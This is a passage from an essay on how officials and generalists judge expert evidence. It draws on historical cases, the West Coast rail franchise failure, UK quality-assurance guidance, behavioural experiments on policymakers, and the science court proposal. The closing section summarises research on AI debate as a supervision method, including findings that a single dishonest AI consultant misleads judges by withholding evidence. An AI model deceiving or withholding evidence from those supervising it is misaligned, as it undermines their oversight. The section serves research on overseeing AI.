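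Historians have corrected Snow's account in several places. Lindemann's paper supported a policy of bombing cities that was already in force but under attack from other departments. The official history by Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, also published in 1961, shows that the Air Ministry had already told Bomber Command in February 1942 to aim chiefly at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. Tizard did not oppose bombing in principle, but he doubted that it could be decisive with the aircraft Britain would have by 1943. Snow also made Lindemann seem an enemy of radar, but Lindemann's earlier quarrel with Tizard was mostly about which other inventions deserved attention.

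Besides consulting Lindemann, the government asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to review the evidence on bombing. In May he reported that he did not expect great results within six months, and that later success would depend partly on better accuracy and on Russia's resistance. After hearing from several sides, Singleton, a generalist, had reached a more cautious conclusion than Lindemann, Churchill's scientist. Lindemann himself had prompted Butt's study of the photographs, which suggests that he did not wish to hide the problem. Blackett worked for the Admiralty, which wanted long-range aircraft to protect convoys, so he was not a neutral critic.

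These corrections make the story less simple, but Snow's warning still holds. Churchill received a clear paper from a friend whose judgement he trusted, and nobody had checked the number of aircraft, their accuracy or the timing before he read it. Tizard sent his objections to Lindemann and the air minister about two weeks later. Lindemann's authority came from physics, but his most important claim was about how people behave when they lose their homes. Churchill needed a second specialist who was free to check Lindemann's figures before they reached him, and at least one person who had studied bombed towns.

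### A railway model used for the wrong job

Seventy years later, Britain's Department for Transport had plenty of technical help and still failed to check a calculation. In August 2012 it announced that the transport company First would replace Virgin in running trains on the West Coast Main Line. In October it cancelled the competition. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of its board, traces the failure to the way officials set the amount that bidders' parent companies had to promise to lend.

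A company that runs a rail franchise usually has little capital of its own. If a recession cuts its income, it may collapse, and the department then has to find someone else to run the trains. The department could reduce this risk by requiring the parent company to promise a loan. A larger loan would keep the franchise running through a worse recession.

The department had a model containing 500 possible paths for the economy. Officials had built it to design a different part of the contract, which changed the operator's yearly payments when national output rose or fell. In early 2012 they decided to use it to set the loans as well. They would enter a bid and increase the loan until the franchise failed in no more than 22 of the 500 paths (4.4 per cent).

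The project team knew the model was not designed for this purpose, but thought there was no time to build another. They also feared that bidders would challenge the model if they saw it. So the team gave them only a simplified table. The bidders, who had the strongest reason to look for mistakes, therefore could not examine the model.

One mistake concerned inflation. The model took the amounts people would actually pay in future years, converted them to 2010 prices, and gave its answer in those prices, but officials read the answer as an amount in future money. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a loan worth £100 million in 2010 prices has to be about £156 million by 2025, so an official who overlooks the conversion will ask for far too little. The Department for Transport's inquiry found that this error understated the loans by nearly 50 per cent. The mistake is easy to make, and the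 inquiry's own list of findings describes it the wrong way round.

Officials also used two different figures for how strongly railway income follows the economy. A 1 per cent fall in national output reduced income by about 1.4 per cent in the model, but by 1.8 per cent in the guidance for bidders. With the higher figure, some loans would have had to be two or three times as large. Ernst & Young, the accountants who tested the model for the inquiry, calculated that with the loans the department actually requested, a franchise might fail in about 30 per cent of cases instead of 4.4 per cent.

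The competition would have failed even with a correct model, because officials did not follow it. Fourteen of them met on 27 June to decide the size of the loans. One version of the calculation required nothing from Virgin, and some officials thought it odd to ask First for a large sum and Virgin for none. They decided to ask First for £140 million more and Virgin for £40 million. The department had promised bidders in February that it would use the model's method, but nobody at the meeting mentioned this. The inquiry found that the committee had treated the two companies inconsistently, though it saw no evidence of bias against Virgin.

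The department's outside technical adviser, Atkins, raised concerns about the loans at least three times, and its outside lawyers questioned the committee's method within days of the meeting. None of this reached Theresa Villiers, the minister who approved the award, in a form she could use. Officials gave her inaccurate written statements about how they had set First's loan. She also had a consultants' report that mentioned concerns about the loans, but it came with a note saying that a review of the report had found no significant problem. The inquiry saw no evidence that anyone had pointed out the relevant passages to her.

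Forster (2012), in *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*, wrote that some officials had hidden concerns from ministers. The inquiry said only that officials appeared to have missed several chances to report the problem, and it made no findings about individuals. In the meantime the department gave Virgin a two-year extension.

A generalist could have asked which year's prices the figures were in. But she would have needed to know that this is a common source of error, and the person she asked would have needed to know the answer. The inquiry heard that officials had reviewed the model internally, but it found no record of any audit. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) likewise describes inadequate quality assurance, unclear responsibilities and stretched resources. The department could call on specialists,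 but it had not made anyone responsible for checking whether the model was suited to this task.

### What Macpherson and the Aqua Book required

The collapse led Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how all departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) made eight recommendations. Departments should check every "business critical" model in proportion to the risk of using it, and admit openly when they had no time to. Suitably specialist staff should be responsible for developing, using and checking these models. Each model should have one senior owner, and important papers based on it should state how much expert challenge it had received. The head of each department should confirm every year that the department had a proper system of checks.

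Macpherson's team also thought that the culture of an office mattered as much as its rules. Several organisations told them that analysts must be able to refuse when someone wants to rely on a model more than its quality justifies. In one department, modellers held regular meetings where each brought a mistake and explained what had gone wrong.

HM Treasury later issued guidance for the whole of government in *The Aqua Book* (2015). The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), distinguishes verification, which means checking whether an analysis does what its designers specified, from validation, which means checking whether it suits its current use. The West Coast model could have passed verification and still failed validation, because its designers had never meant it to set loans. Under the current guidance, people who reuse old work may need to confirm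 that its method and assumptions fit the new task.

It also requires the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the person who did it. A colleague may be enough for a small piece of work, while a risky and complicated model may need outside auditors. The rule applies to brilliant and careless analysts alike, so it would have helped Churchill as much as the Department for Transport.

Departments have followed these rules unevenly. In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers and could not identify any single body responsible for standards across government. In the cases it examined, a second analyst often checked the work but was usually in the same team as the first. In one department's accounts for 2020–21, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody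 had independently verified. The department corrected the errors before publishing the accounts.

Outsiders could not easily make up for weak checks inside government. The auditors looked for public information on 75 of the models and found none for 45. They also found that departments generally presented a single best estimate and seldom analysed in detail how far it might be wrong. The nurses' minister could therefore receive one inflation figure from her own economists without being told how widely outside forecasts differ.

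## Can officials tell strong evidence from weak? The experiments

The four views differ on whether officials can weigh evidence, whether hearing rival experts helps them, and whether agreement among experts is enough reason to defer. Admirers of the all-rounder believe that a capable official can weigh evidence, while Levy and Brewer mostly doubt it. Bazelon expected better decisions when critics could respond to the evidence, but someone who can't follow either expert may gain little from hearing both. Cheng would have a jury accept what the field believes, whereas people who want specialists inside government expect those specialists to check the field's beliefs.

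Whether officials can weigh evidence is the easiest of these questions to test, because a researcher can give them a result and see how they judge it. The survey of American judges tested only how well they could explain scientific ideas.

An official can misjudge evidence in several ways. Suppose a health minister reads a report on a bonus for nurses who stay in their jobs. She may misread the numbers, for instance by noticing the 800 nurses with the bonus who stayed but overlooking the 400 who left. She may look for mistakes only if she dislikes the result. Or she may understand the result but trust a trial of 30 nurses as much as a trial of 3,000. Correcting one of these faults may not correct the others.

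### One table, two labels

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, which then managed overseas aid. They received 2,878 replies. The response rate was 43 per cent at the Bank and 72 per cent at the department. Some respondents read about a trial of a skin cream and saw the four numbers in the first two columns of this table.

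| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The groups differ in size, so the reader has to compare shares. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, against 84 per cent of the 128 who did not, so the cream users did worse. A hasty reader concludes that the cream works because 223, the number of cream users who got better, is much the largest number.

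Other respondents saw the same four numbers under political labels. The rows showed places that had raised the minimum wage and places that had not, and the columns showed whether the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent had risen or fallen. In both versions the researchers swapped the column headings for some respondents, so that the numbers sometimes supported the cream or the minimum wage and sometimes counted against it.

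Sixty-five per cent of those who read about the cream answered correctly, but only 45 per cent of those who read about the minimum wage did, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The researchers also asked respondents to rate their views on a ten-point scale, from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as an incentive. The strongest egalitarians were 6.3 percentage points less likely than people in the middle to read the table correctly when it showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor. Those who most favored larger differences were 7.2 points less likely than people in the middle to read it correctly when it showed that a higher minimum wage helped the poor. These views made no detectable difference among people who read about the cream.

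Political preference therefore affected how officials read a table, but it probably explains only part of the 20-point gap. When the numbers showed harm, 72 per cent of respondents were right about the cream and 48 per cent about the minimum wage. The researchers estimate that even the people most opposed to equal incomes, who should have welcomed that result, would have been right about the minimum wage only about 55 per cent of the time. The minimum wage question was also harder to read, because it mentioned decentralisation and the mobility of capital and counted places instead of patients. Some respondents may have been confused and picked the largest number.

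People with economics degrees were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, but the political label reduced their accuracy about as much as everyone else's. Their training seems to have helped them read tables without making them more impartial.

### How far a study should move a belief

The table had one right answer, but a real study usually leaves some doubt about the size of an effect. Suppose an official expects a cash grant to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and a new study finds a rise of 5. How far she should revise her estimate depends on how sure she was of it and how precise the study is.

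A study's standard error measures how much its estimate would typically vary by chance. To find how much weight to give the new result, she divides the square of her own uncertainty by the sum of that square and the square of the study's standard error. If her uncertainty is 1 point, the weights are as follows.

| Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Weight on the study | Her new estimate |
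|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 80% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 20% | 3.4 |

An official who ignores uncertainty moves by the same amount in every row.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville compared people with this standard. They recruited 400 people, mostly at development workshops and at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and estimated the probabilities again. By chance, some saw a result better than they had expected and others a worse one.

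Before seeing any results, the government officials expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes. The officials were fairly accurate as a group, since the spread of their estimates was similar to that of 36 real studies, but each was too confident in his or her own estimate.

Participants also gave more weight to good news than to bad. The difference in weight was 17 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but it fell to about 8 points and could have been due to chance when Vivalt and Coville left out people whose answers were hard to interpret. The evidence that people neglected the width of the intervals is even weaker, because only one of three versions of that test gave a statistically significant result. Researchers were not detectably better than officials at avoiding either bias,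 though the sample included too few officials to rule out a modest difference.

To estimate the combined effect of these habits, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies. The participant would end up slightly too optimistic, expecting a rise of 4.5 points where the evidence justified 4.1. The participant would also be much too sure, considering a range 2.2 points wide plausible instead of one 3.2 points wide.

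People did take some account of uncertainty, however. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided money between cash grants, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Among those who saw wide confidence intervals, the share given to cash grants was 8.4 percentage points lower than among those who saw narrow ones. Participants apparently noticed and disliked the imprecision, even if they did not adjust their beliefs enough.

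### What officials want from research

Officials who make these mistakes may still value research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They found that mayors and other local officials would pay their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. In a second experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters help collect taxes, and gave them a template letter. Vivalt and Coville cite the work as evidence that research can influence decisions as well as beliefs.

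The mayors' case was favourable because few people have strong feelings about reminder letters. Research suggests that politicians resist evidence more when they have already taken a side. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) cites several studies, including one by Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), which indicate that policymakers are reluctant to change their beliefs and reason their way back to their original choices.

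Officials may also want research without caring much about its methods. Nakajima (2021) asked American state and local education officials to choose between studies that differed in several ways. They sensibly preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between an experiment and an observational study, in which researchers only record what happened.

The difference matters when the people who receive a programme are unlike those who don't. Suppose the schools that treat pupils for intestinal worms are mostly in richer towns. Twenty years later, their former pupils may earn more than others even if the treatment did nothing, because they grew up in richer families. In a randomised trial, researchers choose the schools by lot, so the treated and untreated groups should start out much alike. Making an observational study very large only measures the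 misleading difference more precisely.

### Training in cause and effect

Mehmood and colleagues tried to teach this point to about 200 recruits to Pakistan's elite civil service, called deputy ministers in the paper. The recruits are chosen by an examination that about 15,000 people sit each year. Each recruit said which of two books they would prefer, and a lottery then decided which one they received. One was *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to methods for telling causes from coincidences. The other was *Mindsight*, a self-help book used as a placebo so that both groups did similar work. The recruits wrote two graded essays on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed how to apply it in their jobs.

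About six months after receiving the books, the recruits chose between a deworming campaign and computer laboratories for the schools of a small town in Balochistan. The researchers nudged everyone towards the computers, telling them that "IT is the future". They then told the recruits about a randomised trial in which children who received deworming treatment earned 13 per cent more per hour up to twenty years later, and let them choose again. In the group trained in causal inference, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The self-help group did not respond this way, and some of its members moved their beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence.

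The trained group was also willing to spend 300 per cent more public money on a randomised trial, and 50 per cent less on data that showed only a correlation. Their demand for advice from senior officials stayed the same, so they had not become keener on every kind of evidence. They also scored higher in the academy's examinations on research methods and public policy, which the researchers had not arranged.

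These are large effects for a short course. But the recruits had spent months learning that randomised trials are the best evidence, and the researchers then showed them a randomised trial. Someone who had only learned to trust anything called a trial would have made the same choice. To test whether the recruits could weigh evidence, the researchers would have had to show them a bad trial as well, perhaps one in which half the children had dropped out. The deworming trial also found a larger benefit than many recruits had expected. Those who had expected more than the 13 per cent gain it found did not change their choice, which may have been reasonable, since 13 per cent is still a good return. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether training helps officials give up a favourite policy.

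Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) later registered an expanded study with two experiments, partly to test whether training makes officials more likely to adopt a tax policy supported by causal evidence.

*Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, reports a more recent trial of an online course in behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart from careful calculation. Researchers randomly assigned public officials from Latin America and the Caribbean to take a seven-question test either before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average official tested after the course did better than about four in five of those tested before it. However, the test included knowledge of the course material, and an official who can name confirmation bias in a test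 may still show it when a report contradicts her own policy.

### Discussion and presentation

Banuri and colleagues tested whether discussion, which is cheaper than a course, improves accuracy. They gave the minimum wage table to 81 economists from the British aid department on the morning of a staff retreat. In the afternoon, 78 of them discussed the same question in 39 pairs and answered again. Accuracy rose by 12 per cent. The researchers think discussion helps with this kind of puzzle because people recognise the right answer once someone points it out, but they concede that people may have improved only because it was their second attempt. They reported the results for the two versions of the table together, so it isn't clear whether discussion reduced political bias or only careless reading.

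Discussion did not reduce officials' sensitivity to wording, another weakness the researchers tested. They asked officials to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. The first would save 4,000 people for certain. The second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the main survey, 22 per cent chose the gamble. Other officials read that 8,000 people would die with the first treatment, and that the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Of these, 65 per cent chose the gamble. Working on health made no detectable difference.

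Either treatment is defensible, so nobody in this experiment misread a number or got the answer wrong. But a policy official drafting a memo could change a minister's decision, perhaps without meaning to, by writing about deaths instead of lives saved. The minister can guard against this fairly easily by asking for both versions.

Better presentation may also help people take uncertainty into account. Vivalt and Coville ran a further experiment in which paid online workers bid tokens for the results of studies of differing precision. When shown the precision as a confidence interval, the workers bid about 22 tokens for the most precise study and 17 for the least precise. When shown the same precision as a sample size, they bid about 26 and 15. Someone calculating carefully would have bid about 40 and 5, so the workers gave precision far too little weight in both cases, but they came somewhat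 closer with sample sizes. They also bid more for a 99 per cent interval than for a 95 per cent interval containing the same information, which suggests that many did not know what a confidence interval was.

Nobody in that experiment was recruited as an official. Sample size can also mislead, since a survey of 50,000 people who chose to reply may be worse than a survey of 1,000 people chosen at random.

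On this evidence, discussion and economics training may reduce misreading, and giving sample sizes may make people less likely to ignore uncertainty. The evidence that anything reduces people's bias towards the answer they want is weaker. It comes mainly from the Pakistani recruits, who had little reason to be attached to either project.

### What civil servants do with evidence

An official answering a survey works alone from figures that a researcher has chosen. In a department, somebody decides which figures the minister sees.

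For her doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Knowing in Policy Work* (University of Edinburgh, 2013), Maybin studied civil servants in England's Department of Health. Earlier studies had suggested that research evidence played only a very limited part in national health policy, and she wanted to know what officials relied on instead. She spent 60 hours interviewing them and observing their meetings in 2010 and 2011. Most of the officials were mid-ranking and worked on prominent policies.

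Maybin found that the civil servants needed knowledge to understand what they were trying to reform and to think through how it might change. They also used facts, figures and stories to win support for policies and to defend decisions already taken. But the knowledge that mattered most to their sense of themselves as professionals was how to make policy.

An official looking for a figure to defend a decision can read every table correctly and still mislead the minister by leaving out the tables that don't help. The British civil service code forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts, but the minister can't easily tell when someone has done so. Banuri and colleagues write that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and at hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes and appendices. None of the experiments measured this kind of selection, because the researchers chose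 the evidence themselves.

Departments also have ways to catch mistakes, which a survey leaves out. In *Knowledge brokering inside the policy making process*, Shaxson, Hood and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people, including three former officials and two outside experts, about the use of evidence in Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. Policy officials there specialised in legislation, while scientists and analysts found research for them, explained it and helped them decide what to ask. At work, a statistician or economist could therefore often have corrected a policy official who misread the minimum wage table.

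The interviews can't show how often this happens. Only nine of the 25 people interviewed worked in policy teams, and specialists may overestimate how much their colleagues rely on them. Shaxson and colleagues also didn't ask how officials dealt with ministers, so they couldn't trace how the evidence was used up to the final decision. But their account shows that a department can partly make up for its policy officials' weakness with numbers, provided those officials consult the specialists before settling on a conclusion.

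### From a table to a disputed forecast

The skin cream table was an easy test in one respect, because respondents had all the information they needed and could find the answer by working out two percentages. In Goldman's terms, all of it was exoteric. A correct answer showed only that a respondent could compare the two percentages. More than a third of development staff still got it wrong, so one can hardly expect them to find an error inside a forecasting model without help.

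Survey conditions probably exaggerate some mistakes, though. The online questionnaire took 30 to 40 minutes, and the only reward was a coffee mug for World Bank staff. A minister about to spend £300 million has more reason to check the percentages, and can ask somebody else to do it. But the temptation to favour a wanted answer may well be stronger in office than in a survey, because none of the respondents had promised voters a higher minimum wage or would have had to explain to a party conference why it had failed.

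The lessons about uncertainty are harder to apply to Reed and Shah. Suppose Reed's memo forecasts inflation of 2 per cent, give or take half a point, and Shah's forecasts 4 per cent with the same margin. The minister treats them as equally precise measurements of the same thing and gives no weight to any earlier opinion of her own. The method Vivalt and Coville used as their standard would then give 3 per cent, with a margin of about a third of a point, making her more confident than either economist in a figure they both reject.

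Her arithmetic would be correct, but it would not apply here. Each margin covers only the error that remains if that economist's model is right, and the two models contradict each other about unemployment and wages. The minister can see that the two ranges do not overlap and infer that at least one model is wrong or that both economists are overconfident.

Training like that given to the Pakistani recruits would help the minister a little more. She could ask Shah whether high expected inflation caused the large pay rises of the past, or whether an oil shock caused both. That is a good question, and an intelligent person could learn to ask it in a few weeks. But nobody can run a trial in which half of Britain expects high inflation and the other half does not, so Shah would have to answer with a statistical model of past wages. The minister would again be unable to check the most important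 step in the argument.

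## Does hearing rival experts help?

The minister can't check Shah's statistical model of past wages, but Reed can, and he has a reason to look for mistakes. If he finds one, he will tell the minister, and Shah can then argue that it doesn't matter. Goldman thought such an exchange might show which economist knows more. It might also bring out facts that neither would have volunteered alone.

### Reading a silence

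*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It considers parties whose evidence the decision-maker can verify, so they can withhold information but can't usefully lie. A sceptical and well-informed decision-maker may not need a second party.

A regulator might want to know how safe a factory is, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4. She thinks each level is equally likely. The owner knows the level, can prove it, and wants her to think it is as high as possible. The owner can publish the level or stay silent, and the regulator has to decide what silence means.

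| She reads silence as | Owners who gain by publishing | Levels left silent | Average of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Levels 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

She might begin by treating a silent factory as average, at 2.5. Owners at levels 3 and 4 would then publish, because their true level is better than her guess. Once she realises this, she lowers her estimate of the silent factories to 1.5, which gives owners at level 2 a reason to publish too. Only owners at level 1 stay silent, so she correctly treats every silent factory as level 1.

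This works only if the regulator knows that the owner has a result to hide. Suppose there are 800 factories, of which 400 have never been tested and the other 400 are split evenly across the four levels. The untested factories, whose average level is 2.5, have nothing to publish, and their owners can't prove that no test took place. Owners with a result at level 1 can therefore stay silent and pass as untested. Owners at level 2 also gain by staying silent, because the average level of all 600 silent factories is about 2.2. Even if the regulator reasons perfectly, she rates the 100 tested factories at level 1 more than a full level too high. She could prevent this by making owners register each test before they run it.

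People are also less sceptical than the regulator in the example. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders with private information played a simple game against receivers. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A minister gets little such feedback, because she seldom learns what a memo left out.

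A rival can make up for a regulator's lack of suspicion. If a union wants the factory to look dangerous and has the test result, it will publish whatever the owner conceals, and even a credulous regulator will hear of it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but can help a great deal when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The union also needs access to the result, and if the owner tested the factory privately, the union may know no more than the regulator does.

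### Paying two people to look

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why institutions such as courts use two partisans when one neutral investigator could look at both sides. Their answer is based on the effort it takes to find evidence. The person in charge often can't see how hard an adviser has worked, and can reward him only according to the decision she eventually makes.

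Suppose the minister could raise the nurses' retention bonus, cut it or leave it alone. Her adviser can spend a week looking for a good reason to raise it and another week looking for a good reason to cut it, and each search succeeds half the time. If he reports both reasons, they cancel out and she leaves the bonus alone, as she would if he had found neither. She can't reward him when she leaves it alone, because he could earn that reward by doing nothing. So she rewards him when she changes it.

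An adviser who searches on one side has a 50 per cent chance of the reward. If he searches on both sides and reports everything, he earns it only when he finds exactly one reason, and the chance of that is also 50 per cent. The second week's work gains him nothing. (If he could hide evidence, a second search would pay, but only because he could bury one of the two reasons whenever he found both.)

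Now the minister hires two advocates and rewards one for a rise and the other for a cut. Each succeeds if he finds a reason and his opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time when both search. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance. Both will therefore search if the reward is worth at least four times the effort.

Advocates will also hide evidence. If the one arguing for a rise finds a reason for a cut, he will keep it to himself, and the official will hear of it only if his opponent finds it too. Neither has any reason to mention evidence that the bonus makes no difference to whether nurses stay. The model also leaves out professional pride. An economist who cares about being right may examine both sides without a reward for doing so, and a department with such an economist needs advocates less.

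### The missile hearings of 1969

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptors to defend American Minuteman missiles in their silos against a Soviet first strike. Senators heard scientists on both sides. They disagreed about how many Minutemen would survive an attack in the mid-1970s without a defence, a question that seemed to have a numerical answer. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed Safeguard, said at least a quarter would survive. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago who supported it, said about 5 per cent.

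A simplified calculation shows how easily such a gap can arise. If an attacker aims two warheads at every silo and each has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, a quarter of the silos survive (0.5 × 0.5). If each has a 78 per cent chance, about 5 per cent survive (0.22 × 0.22). Any senator could follow the multiplication, but the chance of destruction depended on the size and accuracy of future Soviet warheads and on how much blast a silo could withstand, which few senators could judge.

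The hearings left senators with two incompatible figures, and in August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a tied vote. Wohlstetter then asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who apply mathematics to practical decisions, to examine how the witnesses had used their analysis. In September 1971 its committee reported serious errors in the opponents' calculations and largely supported Wohlstetter on how vulnerable the Minutemen were. Rathjens and his allies, including the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner, had refused to take part, objecting that the society had picked a narrow question and ignored the main one, whether Safeguard would work.

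The committee seems to have done something the hearings could not. Its members had the training to go through the calculations line by line, and they had more time than a senator. That counts against the idea that an official need only listen to two experts together to judge their evidence.

But the opponents' complaint was also fair. If the Minutemen were vulnerable, that was a reason to want a defence, but it did not show that Safeguard would protect them. An attacker who could destroy Safeguard's radars, for example, might get past it cheaply. The committee said it was not judging whether the government should build the system. A senator who read the review could have accepted that Rathjens had lost the argument about the silos and still voted with him, but the review came two years after the vote.

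### A court for scientific facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had already proposed a better place for such arguments. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) traces the idea to a 1967 article in which Kantrowitz complained that members of scientific advisory committees often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political parts, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

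President Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, chaired by Kantrowitz. Under its plan, advocates for each side would first list which factual claims they accepted and which they disputed. They would then argue the disputed claims before judges who were scientists from other fields, with enough knowledge to follow the arguments but no stake in the outcome. The judges would report which claims nobody contested, what they had concluded about the others, and which they could not settle. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls proposing much the same thing before he joined the task force. In his version, the judges might decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but not how many cancers the country should accept in return for electricity.

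About 250 people discussed the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter became president that month. His advisers had other priorities, and the large experiment never took place.

The proposal had also drawn criticism. The physicist Barry Casper argued that even if judges decide only factual questions, someone has to choose which questions matter, and that choice reflects values. The lawyer Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial procedure was poorly suited to finding the truth because it puts so much weight on fairness to the parties. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute had probably already formed a firm opinion about it. Other critics feared that the verdicts of a "supreme court" of science would silence dissenters.

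Minnesota came closest to using the science court on a real dispute. Farmers in the west of the state were fighting a high-voltage power line across their fields, and Governor Rudy Perpich tried to organise a science court in 1977, but it never met. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts that a state agency held hearings, rejected claims that the line would harm people's health, and won in the state Supreme Court. The line's opponents also blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunshots injured a guard.

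Holding the court might not have ended the protests. Physics Today reported that Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone had interviewed farmers involved in the protest and concluded that health and safety were not their dominant reasons. Casper was hardly neutral by then, and was so moved by the farmers' position that he ran for lieutenant governor on the issue. But if they were right about the farmers' motives, a court confined to health effects could have reached the correct answer and left most of the dispute unresolved, much as the Operations Research Society did.

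### What the small trials found

Mazur and Kantrowitz later ran smaller versions at universities. Mazur refereed a dispute over power lines in New York State. The leading scientists on each side had appeared at the same regulatory hearings during three years of controversy but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought the lines dangerous, wrote down their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and the other side found it much better. Mazur stopped there because the two sides had already identified the facts they disputed.

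Experts in these trials had usually misunderstood one another and disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had thought. The remaining disagreements could not be resolved, generally because nobody had suitable data. Mazur concluded that the court did not need judges, since an honest judge would only report that the answer was unknown. He would keep a referee to help the two sides write a list of their agreements and a shorter list of their disagreements.

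He also thought the trials had answered Casper's objection, because it is a factual question whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, made people ill, whatever one thinks the residents should receive. That is true, but it does not settle whether illness was the right thing to ask about. The evidence from the trials is also thin, because there were only a few, supporters of the idea ran them, and nobody measured whether officials made better decisions afterwards.

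Even so, the minister could copy the method with little effort. Reed and Shah might both accept the unemployment figures and the surveys of what households expect, and disagree only about whether expectations can push up pay while jobs are scarce. She still could not settle that question, but she would know that the forecast depended on it. One of them would probably be reluctant. In all of Mazur's cases, the side that was losing the political argument wanted to take part, and the winning side had to be persuaded.

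The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the court with ordinary citizens as jurors. *Judging the Science*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021), explains that she rejects the clean division between facts and values that Kantrowitz relied on. In her view, scientists working under deep uncertainty must make value judgements to reach any conclusion, so citizens should be able to examine their findings before the findings shape policy.

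A public petition would start the trial, for example over which of three climate policies to use to meet an emissions target. The petitioners would argue one side with some public money, the court's staff would recruit scientists for the other, and randomly chosen citizens would make a recommendation to politicians. The reviewer doubts that jurors would arrive without strong opinions, and worries that the most extreme groups might take over the process. Politicians could also ignore the verdict. Pamuk responds to doubts about competence by citing research on juries and other citizen panels, which she thinks shows that ordinary people can handle complex questions.

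Her version deals with Casper's objection, because the jurors can talk about values openly. But if the jury prefers policy B, the official who receives the verdict can't easily tell whether the jurors believed B's scientists or simply liked B's effects. The official may need to know which if new evidence arrives later.

### Debates with a known answer

When the senators voted, nobody could check whether they were right. AI researchers have since run debates about questions whose answers they already know. They hope that a person, or a weaker AI model, can use a debate to supervise a system with more knowledge.

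*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested how well human judges could answer questions about long stories they had not read. In some trials, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations from it. In others, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a consultant, and the debates were shorter.

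About half of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant had withheld the important evidence, while nearly half of those in debate happened because the honest debater had argued badly. Michael and colleagues inferred that as experts become more skilful, debate should improve and a single dishonest adviser should become more dangerous.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same kind of stories and again keeping them from the judges. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI models, also acting as judges, were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. Both kinds of judge did worse with a single consultant than with a debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate,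 as Michael and colleagues had expected.

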